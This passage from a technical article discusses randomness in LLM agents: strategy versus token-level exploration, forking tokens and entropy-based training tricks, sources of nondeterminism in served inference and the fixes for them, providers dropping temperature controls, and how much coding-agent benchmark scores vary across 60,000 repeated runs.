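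The model writes a new strategy before every action, so the study does not test one random plan per task. Each strategy takes extra time and tokens, and it need not continue the previous one. In the coding environment a strategy covers a whole program, but on a phone it may cover a single tap, so sampling a strategy is close to sampling an action together with a reason for it. Bootstrapped DQN and parameter noise keep each random draw for far longer. In AppWorld the distinction between randomizing plans and randomizing tokens is even less clear, because the "strategy" was everything the model wrote in its reasoning block, so the high temperature applied to all the reasoning and the low one to the code.

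The method also needs a model that can generate different strategies and carry them out. Strategy-Guided Exploration barely improved a Qwen3 model with 600 million parameters, which stayed close to zero on the hard coding problems, but it clearly improved models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each size had only one training run.

### Forks in the reasoning

The case for randomness at the token level starts from the large differences in uncertainty between tokens. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write more than a million tokens of reasoning about competition mathematics at a temperature of 1. About half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which means the model was almost certain of them. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is about that of a fair coin toss when calculated with natural logarithms. The most uncertain tokens, which Wang and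 colleagues call forking tokens, were often words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" that can turn the argument in a new direction. The most certain tokens mainly finished a word or a formula.

They then gave these two groups of tokens different temperatures. Lowering the temperature at the forks hurt accuracy much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the forks worked much better than raising it elsewhere, which could produce nonsense. This resembles mixed-temperature sampling, except that the program measures entropy to find where to add randomness, while Szot and colleagues mark those places with a heading.

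Sampling a token at a fork can decide the agent's plan. Suppose a shop's agent has searched for a customer's order and found nothing. Its next token is "Maybe" or "So", each with a probability of 0.5. After "Maybe", the agent reasons that the order number may contain a typo and asks the customer to check it. After "So", it searches by email address. If the tokens that follow are nearly certain, this one draw decides the plan, and the choice persists because the token stays in the context. If both words led to the same email search, the draw would have the same entropy but affect only the wording. Telling these cases apart requires running the model several times from each option and comparing what it does, much as Rahn and colleagues did with their two buttons.

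The two kinds of draw also leave different records. A reviewer who finds "Maybe" in a log with a probability of 0.5 learns very little about what the agent was choosing between. With a written strategy, the reviewer can read the agent's stated intention, but the log still doesn't list the other strategies the model might have written or their probabilities.

Most uncertain tokens are probably not choices between plans. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compiled phrases of three to five words that guide an argument, such as "let's try a different approach", and that recur across many solutions. More than half of the tokens in these phrases were among the 30% with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens belonged to such a phrase. The true share is likely to be higher, because the list of phrases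 is incomplete by design. Even so, a rule that adds randomness wherever entropy is high will add much of it to phrasing and calculation. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) also finds a mixture, which includes words like "Maybe" and "Wait" as well as mathematical symbols.

Other researchers have built the distinction into training. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (2025) uses a higher temperature for tokens that connect steps of reasoning and a lower one for tokens that state facts. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (2026) trains a second policy that reads the model's internal state to set the temperature before each token.

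*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* reports the best-known result on forking tokens. The model sampled all its tokens as usual, but training updated it using only the 20% with the highest entropy. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average over six mathematics benchmarks was 70.7%, compared with 66.6% when training used every token. The gain was 3.0 points with 14 billion parameters and 0.5 with 8 billion. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results. Most of the useful learning therefore seems to happen at the forking tokens, at least in mathematics. That makes them a plausible place to add randomness, although the experiment did not add any there.

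### Bonuses for uncertainty

The traditional way to keep a policy random during training is an entropy bonus, a term in the objective that grows with the entropy of the policy's output probabilities. In a video game with a few joystick moves, the bonus encourages the agent to try all of them. The usual version for language models rewards uncertainty at every token, including the many that only complete a word.

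Wang, Xu and colleagues tried such a bonus with Qwen2.5-7B. Token entropy rose, the answers grew longer, and accuracy stagnated. The model averaged 34.5% across six benchmarks with the bonus and 38.5% without it, though most of the gap comes from one benchmark, MATH500, and the bonus helped on another.

The version that Szot and colleagues used for comparison adds the bonus to each token's GRPO score. If $A_t$ is that score and $H_t$ the entropy at token $t$, the new score is

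$$A'_t = A_t + \min\left(0.4\,H_t,\ \frac{|A_t|}{2}\right).$$

The limit of $|A_t|/2$ prevents the bonus from outweighing the result of the attempt. It also makes the bonus zero when all attempts in a group fail, because $A_t$ is then zero. This version can keep a model varied on tasks it sometimes solves, but it provides no signal on tasks it never solves, which may be one reason it did not pass the ceiling.

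*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* recommends a different adjustment, called clip-higher. GRPO limits how far one update can raise or lower a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction, and clip-higher raises the upper limit to 28%. Tokens that reach the limit tend to be uncertain ones, so the change mostly affects forks. However, Szot and colleagues found clip-higher harmful in all four of their environments and left it out. They worked on agents, while *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* worked on mathematics, and neither paper explains the disagreement. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the entropy bonus but applies it only to the most uncertain tokens after a tool's reply, where the agent interprets that reply.

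### Branching after a tool call

Branching rollouts, in which training repeats only part of an attempt, also start from tool replies. The program keeps the text up to some point, including the tool results, and has the model write several continuations from there. The model samples tokens as usual, but only the text after the branching point can vary. For example, branching right after a search result keeps the search fixed and varies what the agent does with the result.

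*Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, or ARPO, places its branches by entropy, which in its pilot study rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool call. If $\Delta H_t$ is the change in entropy since the start of the attempt, the program computes

$$P_t = \alpha + \beta\,\Delta H_t$$

and branches when $P_t$ exceeds a threshold. The best setting in its tests began with eight complete attempts and left the other eight of the 16 for branches. With Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO averaged 58.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for GRPO, while making about half as many tool calls in training, because branches reuse the calls before them. On GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools, it raised the score of Qwen3-14B from 36.9% to 43.7%. Giving entropy more weight in the branching rule helped up to a point and then reduced performance.

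Later methods mostly change where attempts branch. *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) discourages repeated branching when several tool steps in a row are uncertain, so that one attempt does not use up the whole budget. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) branches at the tool call, and only when every attempt that used a tool has failed. It varies the action and keeps the reasoning before it, the reverse of Strategy-Guided Exploration.

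ARPO's assumption about tool calls has not held up well. In *APPO*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the most uncertain positions were spread throughout the reasoning. When they let the model continue from many different tokens and checked the answers, branches from higher-entropy tokens did not consistently lead to more varied results. Some high-entropy tokens were rare nouns, such as "march" and "november", where the model was unsure of the word but the choice did not matter to the solution.

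The APPO method scores each possible branching point by multiplying two normalised quantities. One is the token's entropy. The other measures how much more likely the later tokens have become under the current model than under the slightly older version that wrote them, with nearby tokens counting most. A high score is meant to identify a token where the model was uncertain and whose continuation has become more likely with training. On five question-answering benchmarks with Qwen2.5-7B, ARPO averaged 52.7% and APPO 58.1%. With entropy alone as the score, APPO still reached 56.3%. So about two thirds of its advantage came from its other changes, including the freedom to branch anywhere, and one third came from adding the second quantity to the score.

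### Acting before reasoning

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds*, argue that agents need variety in their actions during training, and that written reasoning reduces that variety. Once an agent has written "I need to go to the fridge", its next action is almost certain. They found that the average entropy of the tokens in the action is lower after reasoning than without it, an effect they call Exploration Contraction.

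Their remedy reverses the usual order in the first stage of training, so the model names an action and then writes the reasoning for it. The second stage returns to the normal order. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised success in the household game AlfWorld from 78% with GRPO to 86%, compared with 80% for a higher temperature on all tokens and 82% for an entropy bonus. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GRPO reached 65%, the higher temperature 63%, the entropy bonus 66% and the reversed order 69%. The bonus helped a little in both environments, so the poor result in mathematics does not carry over to every agent task.

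An agent trained with GRPO and no reasoning did about as well, with success rates of 86.8% in AlfWorld and 72.9% in WebShop. The reversed order therefore does not clearly improve success compared with leaving the reasoning out. Zhang and Zhang defend it by arguing that an agent that still reasons copes better with unfamiliar tasks.

The drop in entropy is weaker evidence for their argument than the success rates are. For an action $a$ and the reasoning $y$ before it,

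$$H(a) = H(a \mid y) + I(a; y),$$

where $I(a; y)$ is the part of the variety in actions that comes from differences in the reasoning. If an agent thinks of the fridge half the time and the cupboard the other half, and always acts on the thought, then $H(a \mid y)$ is zero and the actions still vary by a full bit. Zhang and Zhang measured only the uncertainty that remains after the reasoning. Mixed-temperature sampling deliberately keeps that remainder small and tries to increase the other term, by making the agent think of the cupboard more often.

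## Why temperature zero does not make a served model repeatable

The researchers who set separate temperatures for plans and actions ran their models themselves. Most developers send requests to a served model, which runs on a provider's hardware and answers many users at once. Setting its temperature to zero does not guarantee that repeating a request will return the same text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also no longer accept the temperature setting, or now ignore it, on many of their newer models.

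### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition. With three significant digits, the sum of 1,000, 4 and 4 depends on which pair comes first:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \to 1000 + 4 \to 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) \to 1000 + 8 \to 1010.$$

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals.

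A model computes each token's score through a long chain of such sums. Adding in a different order usually changes the score very slightly, and under greedy decoding this matters only when the two best tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case where greedy decoding picked different words in two runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After that, the two runs have different contexts, and their texts usually diverge.

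### How other users change the order

When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, every result is identical to the last bit. The calculation that produces a token's scores normally has no step that adds numbers in the order they arrive. Thinking Machines Lab therefore disputes a common explanation for why outputs vary, which is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add up their results as they arrive. It quotes a version of this explanation from Yuan and colleagues and argues that it misses the real cause.

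The order of addition changes because of batching. A server processes several users' requests together to use the hardware efficiently, and the number it handles at once is the batch size. When the batch is large, each core can do a complete sum for one request. When it is small, some cores would be idle, so the software splits a sum among several cores and then combines the parts. A sum of 100 numbers might be added straight through when the server is busy, but as five sums of 20 when it is quiet. The number of other requests can therefore affect the order of addition, even though their text never enters the calculation.

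In one sense the server is still deterministic, because an identical set of simultaneous requests would produce the same answers, but no user can control what others send.

### Three operations to make batch-invariant

An operation is batch-invariant if its result for one request does not depend on the batch size. Three operations in a typical language model add up many numbers, and Thinking Machines Lab rewrote all three to be batch-invariant.

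RMSNorm rescales the list of numbers that represents a token by dividing each number by the square root of the average of their squares. To make this step repeatable, a server can compute each token's sum of squares on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. Small batches run quickly anyway, so this loses little time.

Matrix multiplication is harder, because the software cuts the matrices into tiles and may use different hardware instructions for small batches, each with its own order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab used one configuration for every size, which made matrix multiplication about 20% slower than with the standard library.

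Attention combines information from all the earlier tokens, so its sums get longer as the text grows. The usual software splits each sum into parts, and the number of parts depends on how busy the cores are. With 1,000 earlier tokens, it might make four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of each part instead. At a size of 256, it makes three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else is running. The KV cache, where a server keeps intermediate results for text it has already processed, can also change the sums. If the software works in blocks of 32 and handles 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones, it needs three blocks for the cached tokens and two for the new ones. Handling all 128 together takes four blocks, so the sums come out differently. The batch-invariant version avoids this by putting cached and new results into one layout before the sum begins.

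### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match at most 7.8% of the time.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They split at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". Both are correct, so this first split changed only the wording. With the batch-invariant software, all 1,000 texts were identical throughout.

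This is one prompt on one model, but it suggests that temperature zero made short answers more repeatable than long ones. A 30-token tool call would often have been identical in every run. An agent that reasons for thousands of tokens before each action has many more chances to reach a near-tie between tokens, and any changed text stays in its context for every later step.

A separate speed test generated 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, using the smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU. The serving program vLLM took 26 seconds in its normal mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a version with better attention code took 42.

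Rounding differences also affect training. If the software that generates the model's attempts rounds differently from the software that updates the model, the attempts come from a slightly different model than the one being trained. In a test on mathematics problems, Thinking Machines Lab found that the reward collapsed partway through training when nothing corrected for this difference. A standard statistical correction prevented the collapse, and so did making the two programs' results identical to the last bit.

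### More digits

Yuan and colleagues looked at precision instead of the order of addition. Most served models use BF16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. FP32, a 32-bit format, has about seven, so changing the order affects the result much less.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published at NeurIPS, tested four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. The worst case was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on AIME 2024. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the configurations in BF16 and did not vary in FP32. Nine points is fewer than three of AIME's 30 problems. On a benchmark with 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about one point in BF16, because gains and losses on individual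 problems largely cancelled out.

The text of the answers changed far more than the scores. On the larger benchmark, over 90% of answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. For an agent, the divergence rate is more relevant than the change in scores, because runs with the same final score may have taken different actions.

FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time. To save memory, Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each layer's weights to 32 bits just before using them. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged when using it. Neither FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees repeatability, because rounding still occurs. But both make flipped tokens rare, even across different kinds of GPU.

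Batch-invariant software gives identical results for any batch size on one kind of GPU, but *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that its results still depend on the GPU's architecture. A provider that serves the same model from two generations of hardware could therefore return different texts for the same prompt.

### Checking the tokens afterwards

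Batch-invariant software also slows down users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 requests running together on SGLang, another common serving program. The server wrote 931 tokens per second in normal mode, but only 415 when one of the 11 users needed a repeatable answer, because all the requests then had to go through the slower software. The paper also reports a speed loss of up to 63% for batch-invariant matrix multiplication, compared with the 20% that Thinking Machines Lab reported. The difference is probably due to different hardware and matrix sizes.

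LLM-42 generates tokens in the fast, unrepeatable way, then checks them before users see any. Suppose the model has drafted the tokens A, B, C and D. The server runs them through the same model again, all at once and in a batch of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. If this pass produces A and B again but X in place of C, the server keeps A, B and X, discards D and continues from X. It also overwrites the cached results with those from the checking pass, because small errors left in the cache could change a later token.

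This works because disagreements are rare and checking a token takes much less work than writing one. With one of the 11 requests marked as needing a repeatable answer, the server still wrote 911 tokens per second. Checking longer stretches takes less work per token, but the server has to rewrite more tokens when one fails. In one test it had to rewrite 7% of its tokens when it checked 32 at a time, and 46% when it checked 256. LLM-42 therefore checks short stretches from several requests in one pass.

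LLM-42 guarantees repeatable text only for requests that a developer marks in advance. If an unmarked agent run goes wrong, an investigator cannot count on reproducing its text, so a developer who may have to explain any run would need to mark every request. With every request marked, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. All these tests used one model with 8 billion parameters.

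### A proof for the whole server

Besides batch size, the way a server processes a prompt can also vary. A server may split a long prompt into pieces whose size depends on the load. It may reuse cached results from an earlier request with the same opening, or recompute them if it has deleted them to free memory. Agents are especially exposed to this variation because each step resends the whole conversation with a little added at the end.

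In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) define deterministic inference to cover all these cases. For a fixed model and installation, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial sampler state must get scores identical to the last bit at every output position, whatever else the server is doing. They then tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, each with two versions of the attention software. Three of these four configurations passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but none did with Gemma 3 4B. One of the vLLM configurations matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between different batches, and in none of 90 between prompts cut into different pieces. A difference in the last bit rarely changes a token, so these figures overstate how often users would see different text, but they show that a "batch-invariant" setting does not fully guarantee determinism.

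Vosti, their own serving program, chooses its calculation methods once, at the start, and never changes them with the load. It reuses cached results only after checking that they belong to exactly the same preceding tokens. A computer-checked proof covers the scheduling and the cache, and a separate program proves that the GPU calculations give equal results in different batches. Vosti also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

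In a simulated agent workload, sessions on Vosti finished 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as with vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but slower than with SGLang's deterministic modes or the normal modes of either program. Vosti runs on a single GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, so it cannot yet run Qwen3-235B, the model in the Feynman test. The proof also holds only for a fixed installation, so a new compiler or GPU may change the output.

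Qin and colleagues also note that a server that always returned zeros would satisfy their definition of determinism, so a deterministic server can still give wrong answers.

### What a seed can and cannot fix

Above temperature zero, a seed fixes the random numbers, but the chosen token also depends on the model's probabilities. A simple sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose interval contains the random number.

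In the first of the two runs that Yuan and colleagues compared, "know" would cover the scale from 0 to 0.4975, with "have" next. In the second, "know" would end at 0.4664. If the seed produces 0.48, the sampler picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. If it produces 0.30, both runs get "know". About 3% of random numbers fall between the two boundaries, so seeded sampling would rarely give the two runs different words at this position, while greedy decoding always does. But greedy decoding can make runs diverge only at near-ties, whereas seeded sampling carries a small risk at every token where the model is uncertain.

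The small chance that rounding changes a token adds up over a long run. At a made-up rate of one token in 10,000, a run of 12,000 tokens would have a 70% chance of at least one change ($1 - 0.9999^{12000}$). After the first change, the contexts differ, so the same random numbers no longer lead to the same text.

A shared server adds a further difficulty. If one generator supplies random numbers to a whole batch, the number that a request receives depends on how many other requests are drawing from it. As Gond and colleagues describe, SGLang avoids this with a sampler that uses a hash function to compute separate noise from each request's seed. It then picks

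$$\arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + g_v \right), \qquad g_v = -\ln(-\ln u_v),$$

where $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, $T$ the temperature and $u_v$ a number between 0 and 1 that comes from the hash. This picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same seed always gives the same noise, but the scores must also be the same, because a tiny change in $z_v$ can alter the winner when two totals are close.

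Yuan and colleagues also tested models at a temperature of 0.7. With the non-reasoning model Qwen2.5-7B in FP32, the average score on AIME 2024 was the same under all six hardware configurations, presumably because the same seed led to the same draws each time. In BF16, the average over 16 runs varied across configurations with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. For the reasoning models, which write much longer answers, scores varied even in FP32.

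### How providers withdrew the settings

Anthropic first rejected custom sampling settings on Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. In its guide for moving to Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells developers who had used temperature zero for determinism that the setting "never guaranteed identical outputs", even on earlier models. Version 1.0 of its Python library no longer defines temperature, top-p or top-k, so code that passes them fails before it sends a request.

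Developers who use OpenAI's GPT-6 family can set the temperature only when the model does not reason before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a request must leave out temperature, top-p and log-probabilities unless its reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna allow that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms in its entry for Astra's release on 3 September 2026 that the model takes no custom temperature or top-p and returns no log-probabilities.

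The seed is also being phased out. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its two main interfaces, marks the seed as deprecated and describes it as a best effort, warning that "determinism is not guaranteed". The page also deprecates the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that let developers notice when OpenAI had changed the software or hardware behind a model. OpenAI can make such changes without changing the model's weights. On 3 February 2026, its *Changelog* reported that an improved serving system made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster with the same weights. Such a speedup can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can occasionally change a token.

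Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may make the model loop or perform worse, especially on complex mathematics and reasoning. Greedy decoding could therefore make an agent that uses these models less capable without making it repeatable. According to the software developer Vincent Schmalbach, Google has since deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore them, and later generations will return an error. Ignoring the settings is worse for an audit than returning an error, because old code keeps running and may still record a temperature of zero that had no effect.

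### Which methods still work

The table shows what remains of the methods for token, plan and action draws on a model such as GPT-6 Astra:

| Method | Where it makes the choice | What it needs | Possible with GPT-6 Astra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | Tokens | Nothing | Yes, and developers cannot turn it off |
| Greedy decoding | Tokens | Temperature zero | No |
| Higher temperature for the plan than for the action | Tokens of the plan | Two temperatures | No |
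| Branching at uncertain tokens | Tokens | Token probabilities | No |
| IdeaSearch and PlanSearch | Plans | Prompts and code | Yes |
| Random draw from a list of plans | Plans | Prompts and code | Yes |
| DORA Explorer | Actions | Log-probabilities | Not in its published form |
| OLIVIA | Actions | The model's internal vector | No |
| Thompson sampling or UCB over recorded rewards | Actions | Rewards and code | Yes |

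The methods that still work need only text from the model and do the rest in the developer's own code. Repeated sampling also still works, but OpenAI's newer models reject the option to request several answers at once, so each attempt needs its own request. On GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off, a developer could still generate the plan in one request at a high temperature and the action in another at a low one. It is unknown whether the extra variety would make up for the lost reasoning, because the experiments with separate temperatures did not test this.

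DORA Explorer needs a replacement for its scores, and neither a uniform draw nor a model's own stated odds did well in the tests described earlier. An open model on the developer's hardware could score the commands the served model proposes, though the scores would measure plausibility under the open model, not the served one.

Without log-probabilities, an auditor also has a harder time establishing how likely an action was. The auditor can send the same context many times and count how often the action comes up. With 100 requests, the standard error is up to 5 percentage points, and an action with a true probability of 1% would not appear at all 37% of the time. The estimate also reflects how the provider serves the model on the day of the test, which may differ from how it ran when the agent acted.

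A random-number generator in the scaffold has none of these problems. With the same seed and the same version of the software, it gives the same numbers however busy the provider's server is. If it chooses between two suppliers from a fixed list, the seed is enough to repeat the choice. If it chooses among five plans the model has just written, the seed may select the third plan again on a second run, but the model may have written a different third plan. The developer then has to save the list as well as the seed.

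## Sixty thousand repeated runs of coding agents

Rounding on a busy server can change a word in an agent's text, which may or may not change what the agent does. Measuring how often such small differences decide whether a task succeeds requires running the same agent on the same tasks many times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, researchers in Stockholm, made 60,000 such runs for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (February 2026).

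The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent receives the project's code and a description of one bug or missing feature. It succeeds if its changes pass the unit tests, which are small programs that check how the code behaves.

The researchers used three open models. Qwen3-32B is a general model, DeepSWE is a version of it with further training on coding tasks, and Devstral-2 is a larger coding model from Mistral. Each model ran in two scaffolds. Nano-agent is a minimal scaffold that the researchers wrote, while R2E-Gym has more features and was used to train DeepSWE. Each combination ran at the model's recommended temperature and again at zero. This gave 12 settings, and the researchers ran all 500 tasks ten times in each. The agents made 1.88 million tool calls, or about 31 per attempt.

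### Scores that move by several points

The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation over the ten runs:

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Score at that temperature | Score at temperature zero |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSWE | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
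| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.6 | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |

Most papers on agents report a score from a single run. In these settings, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst, so a researcher who made only one run could have reported the best score, the worst, or one in between.

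At temperature zero, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same in two of the six rows and rose in the other four. A standard deviation from ten runs can easily be off by a quarter, so these increases are too small to prove that greedy decoding makes scores less stable. However, nothing here suggests that it makes them more stable. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the serving software and the environment, but did not measure the two separately.

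### What a steady score hides

A standard deviation of 1.5 points may not sound like much. But many more tasks change their result than the score suggests, because the tasks that a run gains mostly offset the ones it loses. Suppose the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$ in every run, independently of the other tasks. The variance of its score over $N$ tasks is then

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i (1 - p_i).$$

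For DeepSWE on R2E-Gym at temperature 1, $\sigma$ is 0.015 and $N$ is 500, so the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $N\sigma^2$, or about 0.11. Two runs disagree on task $i$ with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$, so they disagree on roughly 22% of the tasks, or 110 out of 500. Yet their scores typically differ by only about 2 points, or ten tasks. The 110 is rough because $\sigma$ is an estimate.

The pass rates for the same setting also show that results on individual tasks vary a lot. For five runs picked at random from the ten, 15.5% of the tasks were solved by all five (pass^5) and 52.9% by at least one (pass@5), so results were mixed on 37.4%. With Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the best setting in the study, pass^5 was 49.1% and pass@5 was 76.2%, so results were still mixed on 27.1%.

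*WatchPoint* (2026) incidentally found the same thing in web development. It compared agents with and without a simulated user who comments only after a first attempt has failed. The two versions were identical until that point, so their first attempts were in effect repeated runs at temperature zero. With one model, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) succeeded in one run and failed in the other, and with another model 104 of 820 did (12.7%).

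### The first token that differs

Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same task and recorded the position, after the shared prompts, of the first token that differed. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). For Qwen3-32B, it was token 9 at temperature 1 and token 32 at temperature 0. Greedy decoding thus delayed the first difference by only a few dozen tokens in runs that last thousands.

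Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero illustrate the consequences. The task was to change Django, a toolkit for building websites, so that a program could loop directly over the pages of a `Paginator` object. The first 93 tokens of reasoning were identical. At token 94, one run continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". The first run then searched inside one file whose path it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first run failed because it inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second looked at the code more carefully and succeeded.

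The example shows how a difference in wording can become a difference in action, but it doesn't prove that the wording caused the failure. The agent made the fatal mistake later, when it edited the file, and by then the two runs had differed in many other ways. An early first difference is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because two runs that differ at token 5 may still take the same actions for a while.

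### When sampling helps and when it makes no difference

At temperature zero, DeepSWE's score fell by 11.0 points on nano-agent and by 15.2 on R2E-Gym, far more than chance could explain. Devstral-2's score rose by 0.3 and 0.5 points, well within the noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps DeepSWE solve problems. That is plausible, because an agent that samples its tokens can try something else after a command fails, whereas a greedy one may be more likely to repeat itself. But greedy decoding might also make this model's text worse, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. The experiment also does not show that Devstral-2 cannot benefit from randomness. Its recommended temperature is 0.2, already close to greedy, so the change to zero was much smaller than for DeepSWE.

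The choice of temperature can reverse a comparison between models. On R2E-Gym at the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE beats Qwen3-32B, the model it was trained from, by 34.4% to 23.9%. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), DeepSWE loses by 19.2% to 22.3%. An evaluator who used greedy decoding for a cleaner comparison would conclude that the extra training had made the model worse.

Repeated attempts helped even without deliberate sampling. The largest gain from one attempt to five, 24.9 points, came from Devstral-2 on R2E-Gym at temperature zero. Unintended nondeterminism led the agent to take different paths, some of which succeeded. This nondeterminism has drawbacks as a source of exploration, because nobody chose the options or knows their probabilities, and a provider could remove it by changing its software. It also didn't make up for a less suitable scaffold. Devstral-2 solved about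 60% of the tasks at least once in five attempts on R2E-Gym, but 63.8% in a single attempt on nano-agent.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether it has improved. Let $\Delta$ be the true difference between the two versions' scores and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of a single run's score, the same for both. The average of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$.

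Researchers usually count a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance in 5% of comparisons between equally good agents. For a real difference to pass that threshold 80% of the time, it must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. The condition is therefore

$$\Delta \ge (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge 2\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

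With $\sigma$ at 1.5 points, the median in the study, detecting an improvement of 2 points takes 9 runs of each version. Detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. On 500 tasks, that means 36,000 attempts across both versions. One run of each version can reliably detect only differences of about 6 points or more. If one version is truly 2 points better, the worse one will score higher in about 17% of such single-run comparisons.

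The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed and that $\sigma$ is known. Normality is a reasonable assumption here, since 11 of the 12 settings passed a test for it, though such a test has little power with ten runs. Treating $\sigma$ as known makes the answer slightly too low when there are few runs.

More important, the formula treats the 500 tasks as fixed. A developer who wants to know how an agent will do on other tasks of the same kind also has to allow for the choice of tasks. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, write the variance of an average score over $N$ tasks with $n$ runs each as

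$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{Nn},$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between tasks and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between runs of the same task. With a fixed number of attempts, $Nn$ is constant, so the best use of them is to add tasks before adding runs. If $\sigma_b^2$ is five times $\sigma_w^2$, then 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 runs each.

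According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, now requires at least five trials per task. At a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs would be enough to detect a difference of about 2.7 points.

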